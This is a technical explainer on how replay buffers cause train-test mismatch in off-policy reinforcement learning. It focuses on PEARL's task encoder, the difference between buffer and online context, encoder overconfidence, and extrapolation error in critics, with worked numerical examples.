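# Train-test mismatch from replay buffers in off-policy reinforcement learning

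## How an agent adapts to a new task from stored experience

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of them. Because collecting experience takes time and resources, many algorithms store past experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. After training, the agent no longer uses the buffer and sees only the data its own behaviour produces. A train-test mismatch exists when these two sets of data differ enough to make the agent perform worse in use than it did in training. The problem is worst for agents that must keep learning after deployment from a handful of observations, because they practised that learning on stored data and must now do it with data they collect themselves.

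In the ant-goal benchmark, a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a goal on a flat plane, but its input doesn't include the goal's location. It can work out the location only from the rewards it receives as it moves. Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, trained an agent on 100 such goals and tested it on 30 others, in episodes of 200 time steps. The agent had two episodes to locate each new goal and was scored on what it did afterwards. It had practised the same inference throughout training, but from transitions drawn from a replay buffer.

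### Learning one task from a buffer

Reaching one particular goal is a single task, usually described formally as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a distribution over starting states, a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function $r(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For the ant, the state includes the position and motion of its body and legs, and the action is the force it applies at each joint.

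A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy for a fixed number of steps produces an episode (also called a rollout or trajectory). The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) defines the aim of reinforcement learning as finding the policy with the highest expected return.

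Many algorithms train two neural networks, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates the Q-function, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, which is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy $\pi$. The actor is the policy, and training moves it towards actions with high estimated Q-values. Both networks learn from transitions $(s, a, r, s')$, which record a state, an action, the reward and the next state.

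An on-policy algorithm learns only from transitions that its current policy has just produced. Each update changes the policy, so the algorithm discards the old transitions and the agent has to collect more. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) names this as one cause of the poor data efficiency of deep reinforcement learning, where even fairly simple tasks can take millions of steps. An off-policy algorithm can learn from data that another policy gathered, so it keeps its transitions in a replay buffer and draws training batches from the whole buffer. The policy that produced the stored data is called the behaviour policy. In a buffer filled over a long training run, the behaviour policy is a mixture of many policies, from the agent's earliest to its latest.

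Old transitions remain usable because of the form of the critic's update. For each stored transition, training changes the critic so as to shrink the squared error

$$\big(Q(s,a) - [\,r + \gamma V(s')\,]\big)^2,$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of the next state under the *current* policy. Nothing in this expression depends on why the agent chose $a$. The reward and the next state came from the environment, which would have responded with the same probabilities to any policy that took that action in that state. The behaviour policy does determine which states and actions turn up in the buffer at all, but each record is still a valid sample of how the environment works.

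Soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm that Haarnoja and colleagues introduced, is an off-policy method of this kind and the base on which Rakelly and colleagues built theirs. It adds a bonus for randomness to the usual objective:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{(s_t,a_t)\sim\rho_\pi}\big[\,r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\,\big].$$

Here $\rho_\pi$ is the distribution of states and actions that the policy visits, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the policy's action choice, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions and low when it nearly always picks the same one. The temperature $\alpha$ sets the weight of the entropy relative to the reward, and as $\alpha$ goes to zero, the objective approaches the ordinary one. The entropy bonus encourages the agent to try a wide range of actions while it learns. In practice, as Haarnoja and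 colleagues describe it, the agent takes one step in the environment, stores the transition, and then makes one or several gradient updates on batches from the buffer.

### Learning to recognise a task

An agent trained with SAC to reach one goal would have to start training again for the next. Meta-reinforcement learning instead trains an agent on many related tasks, drawn from a distribution, so that it can adapt to a new one within a few episodes. Beck and colleagues note that in practice these tasks usually share their states and actions but differ in their rewards, dynamics or starting states. In ant-goal, only the goal moves, so only the reward function varies. The agent learns how to adapt during meta-training, then at meta-test adapts to a task it has not seen before.

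The ant observes its own position and motion, but it does not observe which task it is in. Beck and colleagues therefore treat meta-reinforcement learning as a decision problem with a hidden state, where the hidden part is the identity of the task. The best policy for such a problem depends on the whole history of the interaction, or on a sufficient summary of that history, such as the probability of each possible task given everything observed so far. One family of methods computes an approximate summary explicitly, and its vocabulary runs through most of the research on buffer mismatch:

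- The *context* $c$ is the set of transitions from which the agent infers its task.
- The *task encoder* $q(z \mid c)$ is a network that maps the context to a probability distribution over $z$.
- The *task variable* $z$ is a short vector that stands for the inferred task. The policy receives it as an extra input and becomes $\pi(a \mid s, z)$, so that the same network can send the ant north for one value of $z$ and east for another.

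Beck and colleagues point out that in supervised meta-learning a fixed dataset defines the task, whereas a meta-reinforcement-learning agent has to collect the data for its own adaptation. A few-shot image classifier, for example, learns to recognise a new kind of object from, say, five labelled pictures that it receives as part of the task. The agent's context depends on the policy that gathered it, and two policies in the same task can produce contexts with little in common.

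On-policy methods avoid this mismatch. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), one of the best known, runs its initial policy in a task, takes a gradient step on the resulting episodes, and continues with the adapted policy. It does this at both meta-training and meta-test, so the adaptation data come from the same kind of source. However, on-policy methods need many samples. Rakelly and colleagues ran MAML and two other on-policy methods for 100 million environment steps each, and report that their own off-policy algorithm needed 20 to 100 times fewer samples in meta-training.

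### PEARL's training loop

That algorithm is PEARL (probabilistic embeddings for actor-critic RL). Much of the later work on the mismatch either modifies it or uses it as a baseline. The open-source reinforcement-learning library garage includes a version that its developers adapted from the original. *Probablistic Embeddings for Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Liu) lists default settings that give numbers for each step.

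Each training task has its own replay buffer. With 100 tasks, the agent first gathers 2,000 transitions in each. At the start of every later iteration, it collects new data in five randomly chosen tasks, so each task gets new transitions about once every 20 iterations on average. In each of the five, the agent gathers 400 transitions, or two episodes, with $z$ drawn from a standard Gaussian prior, which represents knowing nothing yet about the particular task. It then gathers 600 more, re-inferring $z$ after each episode. All 1,000 transitions go into the task's replay buffer.

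The iteration continues with 2,000 gradient steps. At each step, the program picks 16 tasks and draws two batches for each one. The first batch has 256 transitions from anywhere in the task's buffer and trains the actor and the critic. The second has 100 transitions from a smaller store of more recent data and serves as context for the encoder. Rakelly and colleagues say their main insight is that the encoder and the policy can be trained on different data.

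The encoder processes the context one transition at a time. For the $n$-th transition the network outputs a mean $\mu_n$ and a variance $\sigma_n^2$ for each component of $z$ (five components, in Liu's list), and these define one Gaussian factor. The distribution over $z$ is the product of all the factors:

$$q(z \mid c_{1:N}) \;\propto\; \prod_{n=1}^{N} \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_n, \sigma_n^2).$$

A product of Gaussians is again a Gaussian once it has been rescaled, and its mean and variance have a simple form:

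$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\sigma_n^2}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2 \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\mu_n}{\sigma_n^2}.$$

Each transition contributes a factor that estimates $z$, and factors with smaller variance get more weight. The order of the transitions doesn't matter. Rakelly and colleagues chose this form because an unordered collection of transitions is enough to identify an MDP. More transitions always make the estimate of $z$ more certain. If every factor has a variance of 1, for example, 100 of them give $z$ a variance of 0.01.

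The encoder computes each factor from a single transition, so if the individual variances are similar, a hundred near-copies of one observation produce as confident an estimate of the task as a hundred varied observations. In *Learning Context-aware Task Reasoning for Efficient Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhou and He (2020) object to PEARL's encoder, arguing that the transitions in an episode are not independent draws and that a weighted average cannot capture how they depend on one another.

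With the distribution in hand, the program samples a value of $z$ and appends it to the state, for the actor and the critic alike. The critic's error is the same as before, with $z$ as an additional input:

$$\big(Q(s,a,z) - [\,r + \gamma V(s',z)\,]\big)^2.$$

This error trains both the critic and the encoder, since a better $z$ makes the returns easier to predict. For the ant, a critic without information about the goal can at best predict the average return over all goals, so the encoder reduces the error by providing information that distinguishes the goals. The actor's updates do not change the encoder. Rakelly and colleagues also tried training the encoder to maximise the actor's returns or to reconstruct states and rewards, but found that training it through the critic worked better than either.

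The encoder's loss also includes a penalty, $\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid c)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$, that grows as the inferred distribution moves away from the prior. This term penalizes the information that $z$ carries about the context. It is meant to leave in $z$ only what the agent needs for the task, which should reduce overfitting to the training tasks.

With Liu's settings, the agent trains on each stored transition about 1,500 times on average. It collects about 2.7 million transitions across all tasks over 500 iterations. The same run takes a million gradient steps, each using 16 batches of 256 transitions, so the actor and critic use stored transitions roughly 4.1 billion times. An on-policy method would need new experience for nearly every update.

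### Where the data source changes

At meta-test the weights of all the networks stay fixed, and only the context and $z$ change. Faced with a new task, the agent goes through a short loop:

1. It starts with an empty context and draws $z$ from the prior.
2. It runs the policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ for a whole episode with that one value of $z$, a way of exploring known as posterior sampling.
3. It adds the episode's transitions to the context, computes $q(z \mid c)$, and draws a new $z$.
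4. It repeats the last two steps until it has used up its exploration episodes.

For the ant, the first draw of $z$ amounts to a guess at the goal. The robot runs to a place where a training goal might have been, and the rewards along the way indicate how wrong the guess was, so the second episode starts from a better one. After two episodes, the agent recomputes $z$ from everything it has seen, and the next episode counts towards its score.

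The mismatch is in the encoder's input. In meta-training, the encoder computes $z$ from *buffer context*, a random batch of stored transitions from the task. At meta-test, it computes $z$ from *online context*, the transitions that the agent's exploration policy (whatever policy it uses to gather context in a new task) has produced in the last few hundred steps. The encoder and the actor have the same weights as in meta-training, but that training never included online context.

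Rakelly and colleagues write that meta-learning typically rests on the principle that "meta-training time should match meta-test time". In their example, a classifier that will have to learn from five pictures at test should train on sets of five. Off-policy training breaks this principle because the data in the buffer differ systematically from what the policy will see when it explores a new task. The amount of data can also differ. In Liu's settings, the encoder trains on 100 transitions at a time, but an agent that keeps everything from two 200-step episodes gives it 400. If the factors have similar variance, the encoder's distribution over $z$ will have a quarter of the variance it had in training, even if the extra transitions add no new information.

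The argument for training the critic on old data does not apply to the encoder. The critic's error is computed for one transition at a time, and each transition is a fair sample of how the environment responds to one action. The encoder infers the task from a whole set of transitions, and the make-up of that set depends on the policies that collected it. Suppose that nearly every buffer context for a training task includes a few transitions close to the goal. The encoder can then learn to locate the goal from those few and give the others little weight. If the ant in a new task has so far wandered only far from the goal, the context lacks those informative transitions, and the encoder has barely been trained to use the ones it does contain.

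The earliest evidence of how much harm this mismatch does is thin. Rakelly and colleagues report that they could not get a straightforward combination of meta-learning and value-based off-policy learning to work at all. They also failed with an off-policy algorithm that used a recurrent network to keep track of its history. They suspected that the mismatch in the adaptation data was one cause of the second failure, along with the difficulty of training on whole trajectories, but they did not separate the two effects.

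Wang and colleagues ran PEARL's public code on the ant-goal benchmark and got a curve that disagreed with the published one. They suspected that the published curve showed performance on *training* tasks with context from the buffer. On 22 May 2020, Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues noted in PEARL's code repository that the ant-goal experiment did not reproduce correctly, but they gave no cause, and the suspicion remains unconfirmed. If Wang and colleagues are right, the published curve measures how well the agent uses data it trained on, and the more relevant result, its performance on an unseen goal after two episodes of its own, was lower.

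### Growing buffers and fixed datasets

PEARL's meta-training is online, meaning the agent keeps acting in the training tasks and the buffers keep growing. With the default settings, a task's buffer ends up with about 27,000 transitions, far below garage's default capacity of one million, so it never discards any. At the end of training, it still holds the agent's first, nearly aimless episodes along with its most recent ones. To get context that resembles the current policy's behaviour, a program can sample the recent episodes or collect new ones.

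In *offline* meta-training the agent has no such option, because it receives a fixed dataset for each training task and never acts in those tasks itself. This makes the approach attractive where trial and error is dangerous or slow, as with physical robots. The behaviour policy may be a human operator, a hand-written controller, or a set of agents that each mastered one of the tasks. The term buffer context covers these datasets too, since the encoder uses them in the same way. The agent first produces online context at meta-test, in a task it has never seen, and its encoder must interpret that context without having trained on any online context.

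## How buffer context differs from online context

The policy acts on $z$ and never receives the context behind it, so any harm from mismatched context has to pass through $z$. Pong, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Online Self-Supervision*, accordingly described the problem as a shift in the distribution of $z$. Write $p_{\text{buf}}(c \mid \mathcal{T})$ for the distribution of contexts that a buffer supplies for a task $\mathcal{T}$, and $p_{\text{on}}(c \mid \mathcal{T})$ for the contexts that the agent's exploration policy produces in the same task. Averaging the encoder's output over each gives two distributions of the task variable:

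$$p(z \mid \text{buffer}, \mathcal{T}) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{buf}}}\big[q(z \mid c)\big], \qquad p(z \mid \text{online}, \mathcal{T}) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{on}}}\big[q(z \mid c)\big].$$

*Context shift* is the difference between the buffer and online distributions of contexts, and it affects the agent to the extent that the corresponding distributions of $z$ also differ.

The encoder can shrink the difference between buffer and online context but can't increase it, as measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Because both kinds of context pass through the same network, the KL divergence between the distributions of $z$ is never larger than that between the distributions of contexts. For example, suppose the ant in the stored data always led with its left legs and the deployed ant leads with its right.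 An encoder that relied only on positions and rewards would give the same $z$ for both, and the shift would do no harm.

Pong and colleagues compare the distributions of $z$ pooled across tasks. Comparing them within each task is a stricter test. If an encoder given online context mistook every northern goal for a southern one and vice versa, the distribution of $z$ over all tasks could stay exactly as it was in training, even though the ant ran the wrong way in every task.

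Other shifts can occur alongside this one. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists context distribution shift and policy distribution shift as separate difficulties. Policy distribution shift concerns the states and actions on which the actor and critic train, and it can hurt an agent even if its encoder has inferred the task perfectly.

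An unfamiliar $z$ can also come from an unfamiliar task. If every training goal lay within ten metres of the start and a new one lies twenty metres away, even an ideal context may produce a $z$ that the policy has never acted on. Jeong, Shin and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* and argue that a better encoder does not fix it. An encoder that packs the training tasks more tightly leaves a wider gap between them and the new one. With context shift, by contrast, the task may lie well inside the training range, and the problem is the agent's data about it.

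### Where the difference comes from

At Liu's default settings, one of PEARL's replay buffers holds about 27,000 transitions by the end of meta-training, from about 135 episodes collected throughout training. A random batch of 100 transitions would include data from about 71 of those episodes. At meta-test, the ant agent's context comes from two episodes, both collected with the final policy.

Random sampling also breaks up the episodes. The order of the transitions does not affect PEARL's encoder, but which ones are sampled does. Neighbouring steps in an episode are nearly identical because the ant moves only slightly in one step. A random batch of 100 transitions from 27,000 contains fewer than one pair of neighbouring steps on average, whereas the 400 transitions of two complete episodes contain 398 such pairs.

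A batch drawn from dozens of episodes also covers more of the environment, which Wang and colleagues gave as one reason their agents did better with buffer context. They plotted rewards from three consecutive exploration episodes of PEARL in ant-goal, which ranged only from about −7 to −3. The agent had collected neither the rewards near zero that would mark the goal nor the very low ones that would rule out other places.

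The episodes also differ in where their $z$ came from. According to Pong and colleagues, PEARL's main buffer mixes episodes in which $z$ came from the prior with episodes in which the agent had already inferred $z$, while the encoder's separate buffer holds only episodes with $z$ from the prior. Each episode in the encoder's buffer therefore starts from an independent guess about the task. At meta-test, only the first episode starts from such a guess, because the agent infers the second episode's $z$ from the first. If the encoder infers the wrong goal from the first episode, the agent heads towards that goal in the second and may collect little data that would correct the mistake.

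These differences matter more in some methods than in others. Rakelly and colleagues renewed the encoder's store of recent data every 1,000 training steps, and in Liu's settings a training context may come from as few as two episodes by a nearly current policy. The age of the data and the number of episodes then hardly differ between training and test. But the encoder still trains on a scattered sample of those episodes, and not on a second episode that follows from the first. With a fixed dataset, the differences depend on who collected it.

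### Sixty-four transitions from one episode

A narrow context also makes the encoder overconfident, as a calculation with PEARL's product of Gaussians shows. Suppose the task variable has a single component, whose correct value in some task is $z^*$, and each transition yields an estimate $\mu_n = z^* + e_n$, where the error $e_n$ has mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose also that the encoder has learned this variance correctly, so that $\sigma_n^2 = 1$. For a context of $N = 64$ transitions, the product of the factors has a variance of $1/64$, or a standard deviation of 0.125, and its mean is the plain average of the 64 estimates.

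That average is as accurate as the encoder's output implies only if the errors are independent. If every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{1 + (N-1)\rho}{N}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the variance is $32.5/64$, or about 0.51, and the standard deviation is about 0.71. The typical error is almost six times what the encoder's output implies, and the 64 transitions provide about as much information as two independent ones.

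A correlation of this kind arises if half of the error's variance belongs to the episode as a whole and half to the individual transition. All the transitions of an episode in which the ant stayed on one side of the goal, for example, might push the estimate the same way. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, since the real correlation depends on the task and on the trained encoder. On the same assumptions, other contexts give these figures (where there are two episodes, each supplies half of the transitions):

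| Context | Standard deviation from the encoder | Actual standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 64 transitions from 64 episodes | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 64 transitions from two episodes | 0.125 | 0.51 |
| 64 transitions from one episode | 0.125 | 0.71 |
| 400 transitions from two episodes | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The bottom row matches the full context an ant has after its two exploration episodes. Going from 64 to 400 transitions makes the encoder far more confident but barely changes the actual error.

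This affects how the agent explores. With a standard deviation of 0.125, about 95% of the values the agent draws for its next episode lie within 0.25 of the average. The correct value also lies in that range 95% of the time if the errors are independent, but only 27% of the time if all 64 transitions come from one episode and the errors are Gaussian. When the correct value lies outside the range, the agent keeps testing slight variations of one wrong guess, although posterior sampling is meant to try the alternatives that the evidence leaves open.

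Meta-training on batches from a whole buffer does little to correct the encoder's overconfidence. Among 64 random transitions from 135 episodes, few share an episode, and their average has an actual standard deviation of about 0.14, close to the 0.125 that the encoder outputs. The encoder is trained on the critic's error, which would hardly fall if the encoder became less confident.

For 64 transitions from one episode, the correct variance for each factor would be 32.5 instead of 1. The encoder can't switch between the two values because, as Wang and colleagues point out, PEARL's encoder weights each transition without access to the others. Testing the encoder on new tasks would also miss the problem if the test used shuffled data from a buffer. An encoder trained on contexts from one or two recent episodes is exposed to some of the correlation and can learn larger variances, but those variances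 suit only the number of transitions it trained on. For 400 transitions from one episode, the correct variance would be 200.5.

### Testing one policy with two contexts

The direct way to measure the damage is to change the source of the context and nothing else. The experimenter takes a trained agent and a task, computes $z$ once from stored transitions and once from the agent's own exploration, runs the same policy with each, and compares the returns:

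$$\Delta = J\big(\pi, \mathcal{T};\, z \sim p(z \mid \text{buffer}, \mathcal{T})\big) - J\big(\pi, \mathcal{T};\, z \sim p(z \mid \text{online}, \mathcal{T})\big),$$

where $J$ is the expected return. The weights and the task are the same in both runs, so a consistent difference has to come from the context. If both contexts have the same number of transitions, size drops out as a cause. For a task outside the training set, the experimenter has to collect the stored data beforehand, which an agent in use could not do. The run with buffer context therefore shows what the policy achieves with a well-inferred $z$, and $\Delta$ is how much of that it loses when it has to find $z$ by itself.

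Wang and colleagues made this comparison in 2020 for PEARL and their own algorithm, CASTER. They used new tasks in three environments: ant-goal, a simulated two-legged cheetah that has to run at a target speed (cheetah-vel), and a point that moves to a goal on a plane (point-robot). The buffer context had as many transitions as two exploration episodes. PEARL did worse with online context than with buffer context in all three environments.

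Wang and colleagues plotted the gaps and gave one relative figure for them. The performance drop was up to 75% smaller for CASTER, which explores with a separate, more random policy, than for PEARL. They picked these environments because they found them the most prone to the mismatch, so the results are weak evidence of how large the gap is in an average task.

In a further experiment on point-robot, Wang and colleagues trained versions of the agent with different encoders and exploration policies. All of them earned about the same return when given buffer context, and some performed better than others only when given online context. A comparison using buffer context alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that the choice of encoder and exploration policy hardly mattered.

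This is why it matters whether PEARL's published ant-goal curve shows training tasks with buffer context, as they suspected. Even if it does, the gap between the published and reproduced curves would not isolate the effect of context shift, because the curves would differ in both tasks and context.

Pong and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of context using an agent trained on a fixed dataset. Their environment, Ant Direction, rewards a four-legged robot for moving in a direction that it has to discover. They took the dataset from a PEARL run that they stopped after 100 iterations, keeping 1,200 transitions per task for the actor and critic and 400 for the encoder. After training, they gave the encoder context from the dataset and context from the agent's own exploration, and measured the KL divergence between its output and the prior. Online context produced distributions of $z$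 substantially farther from the prior. The policy's return rose above its earlier level when $z$ came from the dataset, but fell when $z$ came from the policy's own exploration.

The KL result is harder to interpret than the fall in return. For one component of $z$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence from a standard Gaussian prior is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\big).$$

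The divergence from the prior grows when the mean moves away from zero or the encoder becomes more confident. An encoder that recognised it had little evidence would have stayed close to the prior, so the larger values for online context suggest that this encoder did not recognise it. However, in a product of Gaussians, the number of transitions alone can increase the divergence. Sixty-four factors with a variance of 1 contribute about 1.6 through the variance terms, and 400 such factors contribute about 2.5, whatever the transitions contain. Similar values for buffer and online context would not have ruled out a shift either, since two distributions can be equally far from the prior in opposite directions.

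Both experiments are several years old and concern PEARL or close relatives of it, but the gap also appears in newer work. *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference and Adaptive Correction* (Wang, Li and colleagues, January 2026) presents FLORA, an offline method whose encoder passes a Gaussian through a chain of invertible functions so that the distribution of $z$ can take more complicated shapes. At meta-test, FLORA performed better and with less variance when its context was collected in advance than when it came from the agent's own exploration, so the more flexible distribution had evidently not closed the gap.

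FLORA's main results use context collected in advance, a choice Wang, Li and colleagues take from an earlier offline method, FOCAL. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises FOCAL for assuming that the context at meta-test comes from a distribution similar to its training data, which limits where the method applies. Scores obtained this way correspond to the buffer half of the two-context test. For instance, FLORA's 71% success rate at pushing an object around a wall is for an agent that is given recorded trajectories from the new task before it starts.

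### Unfamiliar or uninformative

A fall in return with online context has two possible explanations. The context may contain enough information to identify the task, but in a form the agent has not learned to use, or it may contain less information about the task. Further training can fix the first problem, while the second requires better exploration.

Wang, Li and colleagues use a version of point-robot that is simple enough to allow a pure case of each. The robot starts at the centre of a semicircle of radius 1, the goal lies somewhere on the arc, and the reward depends only on the distance to the goal.

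The robot collects uninformative context if it runs straight up the middle of the semicircle, towards the point at 90 degrees. Every position on this path is equally far from a goal at 60 degrees and a goal at 120 degrees, so the states, actions and rewards are identical in the two tasks. No encoder can tell the tasks apart from this context, however it was trained. A buffer context with a single transition from well off the middle line would be enough to distinguish the two tasks.

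As an example of unfamiliar context, suppose the buffers contain only smooth, straight runs in many directions, while the learned policy runs up the middle with a constant side-to-side wobble. Whenever the robot is off the middle line, it is closer to one of the two goals, so in a noiseless simulator the reward in this context identifies the goal. But the encoder has never trained on such movements, so the $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n^2$ it computes for them could be almost anything. Pong and colleagues give an example of this kind, in which a human operator recorded smooth movements of a robot arm but the learned policy jitters. The jitter doesn't necessarily stop the robot from exploring, but it can make the encoder's inference inaccurate.

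The calculation with 64 transitions combines both problems. The average of 64 estimates from one episode has a standard deviation of 0.71 because the context contains little information, and retraining the encoder on single episodes of that length would not reduce this error. That training could, however, teach the encoder to output the correct figure instead of 0.125.

Retraining can in principle separate the two explanations. Freeze the exploration policy, collect online contexts with it in the training tasks, and retrain the encoder and the policy that acts on $z$ using those contexts. Let $J_{\text{old}}(\text{buffer})$ and $J_{\text{old}}(\text{online})$ be the returns of the original agent with each context, and $J_{\text{new}}(\text{online})$ the return of the retrained agent with online context. The gap then splits into two parts:

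$$J_{\text{old}}(\text{buffer}) - J_{\text{old}}(\text{online}) = \underbrace{J_{\text{new}}(\text{online}) - J_{\text{old}}(\text{online})}_{\text{unfamiliar}} + \underbrace{J_{\text{old}}(\text{buffer}) - J_{\text{new}}(\text{online})}_{\text{uninformative}}.$$

If the original agent earned 100 with buffer context and 60 with online context, and retraining raised the 60 to 90, then 30 of the 40 lost points would come from unfamiliarity and 10 from missing information. The exploration policy has to stay frozen during retraining, because if it improves, the new contexts may be more informative than the old ones and the split no longer holds. The retraining also has to be about as thorough as the original training, or some of the loss from unfamiliarity will be counted as missing information.

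Simpler experiments can give partial answers. One is to train a separate network to predict the goal from online contexts. If it locates new goals as accurately as a similar network does from buffer contexts, the online contexts contain the necessary information. A failure would be less conclusive, because the network might be too weak. Another experiment is to replace the random batch of buffer context with two complete stored episodes, which keeps the individual transitions familiar but makes them less varied. If the return drops to the level seen with online context, the narrower sample can account for the whole gap.

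Among published experiments, those by Pong and colleagues come closest to the retraining test. They plotted where the ant went in Ant Direction before and after a second phase of training, in which the agent gathered new experience and labelled it with rewards that it had learned to predict. Before this phase, the ant moved in many directions when its $z$ came from the dataset, but only up and to the left when its $z$ came from its own exploration. Afterwards, it moved in many directions with either source of $z$. The exploration episodes barely changed, and went mainly up and to the left both before and after. Returns on new tasks also rose during the second phase in all six environments. Since the agent learned to do better with much the same kind of context, the original context must have contained information that the agent had failed to use.

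This supports unfamiliarity, the explanation that Pong and colleagues favour. In their account the encoder's output was unfamiliar to the *policy*, whereas in the wobbling-robot example the encoder misreads the context. According to their main text, the encoder was frozen in the second phase, which would support their account because only the policy and the critic could have improved. But an appendix describes the encoder as training in both phases, so the improvement could have been in the encoder too. The plots also cover only one environment, and small changes in the exploration episodes could have added information without being visible in a drawing of the ant's path.

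Wang and colleagues attribute the strong results with buffer context to its wider coverage, so they lean towards the view that online context lacks information. Their comparison of the two contexts cannot confirm this, because buffer context was also more familiar. Another of their results suggests that online context contained information that PEARL's encoder failed to use. On point-robot, with the special exploration policy switched off, an encoder that relates the transitions to one another did better with online context than PEARL's product of Gaussians did. This result is not decisive, because each encoder supplied the $z$ with which its own agent explored, so the better encoder may also have received better contexts.

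For FLORA, Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that context collected in advance is "more informative" about the task. Their comparison shows that it leads to higher returns, but this could also be because the encoder was trained on the same kind of data. Their explanation is plausible in their case, because their datasets come from agents trained separately on each task, and the path of an agent that has already learned to reach the goal can reveal what the goal is. They did not retrain the encoder on online contexts or measure how accurately such contexts identify the task.

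## Value estimates for actions the buffer does not contain

Context shift affects the task encoder, but the actor and critic also learn from stored data. *State-action shift* is the difference between the states and actions in the buffer and those that the current policy visits. The definition involves no task variable, so the shift also affects an agent with only one task, such as an ant that always runs to the same goal. Most research on this shift concerns single-task agents.

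Write $d^{\mathcal{B}}(s,a)$ for the distribution of state-action pairs in the buffer and $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ for the distribution that the current policy produces. One measure of the shift is the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s,a}\big|d^{\mathcal{B}}(s,a) - d^{\pi}(s,a)\big|,$$

which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no pair in common. Chaudhary, Mondal and Behera (2025), in *MOORL*, consider a dataset in which a fraction $\lambda$ of the episodes is old and the current policy produced the rest. If no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size, the average return in this mixture differs from the current policy's own by at most $2\lambda R_{\max}\mathrm{TV}/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards of at most 1 and equal parts of old and new data, a distance of 0.1 allows a difference of 10, on a scale where the highest possible return is 100.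 But this bound concerns the returns in the data, and an agent that learns from the data can do far worse.

### How an error in the critic spreads

The critic's target contains the value of the next state, which the buffer does not record. The critic has to estimate it, using an action that the current policy would take there. Without SAC's entropy term, the loss is

$$L(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal{B}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')}\,\bar{Q}(s',a')\big)^2\Big],$$

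where $\bar{Q}$ is a delayed copy of the critic that keeps the target from moving at every update. The average is over the buffer, so $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$ all come from real experience. The action $a'$ comes from the current policy, and the buffer may contain no transition in which an agent took $a'$ in $s'$, or anything similar. In that case, $\bar{Q}(s',a')$ may be little more than a guess.

Learning one estimate from another in this way is called bootstrapping, and it passes errors backwards. Suppose $\bar{Q}(s',a')$ is too high by 1. The critic then learns to overestimate the value of the preceding pair by $\gamma$ and the pair before that by $\gamma^2$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a pair a hundred steps earlier on the same path still has an error of 0.37, even if the buffer contains plenty of data on it. To correct the original error, the critic would have to train on a transition that starts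 with $(s',a')$, and the buffer has none.

Errors in value estimates for actions with little or no data are called extrapolation error. The actor's updates make these errors matter more by moving the policy towards the actions with the highest estimates, which tend to be overestimates. For example, if ten actions are all worth exactly 0 and their estimates have independent Gaussian errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate is too high by about 1.54 on average.

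Q-learning algorithms have no separate actor and take the maximum over actions inside the target itself. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) use this to explain why it is difficult to train a chemical reactor's controller from historical records. The maximum includes actions missing from the records, so the value estimates are far too high and the policy learns to exploit value that does not exist.

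### Two records and a straight line

Extrapolation error can ruin a policy even without bootstrapping. Consider a task that lasts one step, in which the agent picks a number $a$ between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of

$$1 + 0.875a - 1.875a^2.$$

The agent has no access to this formula. Its buffer contains a reward of 1.0 for action 0 and a reward of 1.1 for action 0.2, and its critic is linear. The critic fits both points exactly with the line $1 + 0.5a$, which predicts a reward of 1.5 for action 1. The policy therefore picks action 1, where the true reward is 0, the lowest available. The best action is about 0.23, just outside the range of the data, with a reward of 1.10.

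If the agent continues to collect data, it soon corrects the mistake. It tries action 1, receives a reward of 0, and stores the result. The least-squares line through the three points is about $1.14 - 1.11a$, so the policy switches to action 0 and earns 1.0. More old data slows the correction. With 1,000 records of each original action in the buffer, the agent would have to try action 1 eleven times before the slope turned negative. If the buffer is frozen, the agent never corrects the mistake, and more training can't help because the line already fits every record.

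This kind of correction works only on values that are too high, because the policy moves toward actions with high estimates. In the example, the new line gives action 0.2 a value of 0.92, below its true value of 1.1. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will never try 0.2 again and correct the error. It needs some randomness in its behaviour, which SAC's entropy bonus provides.

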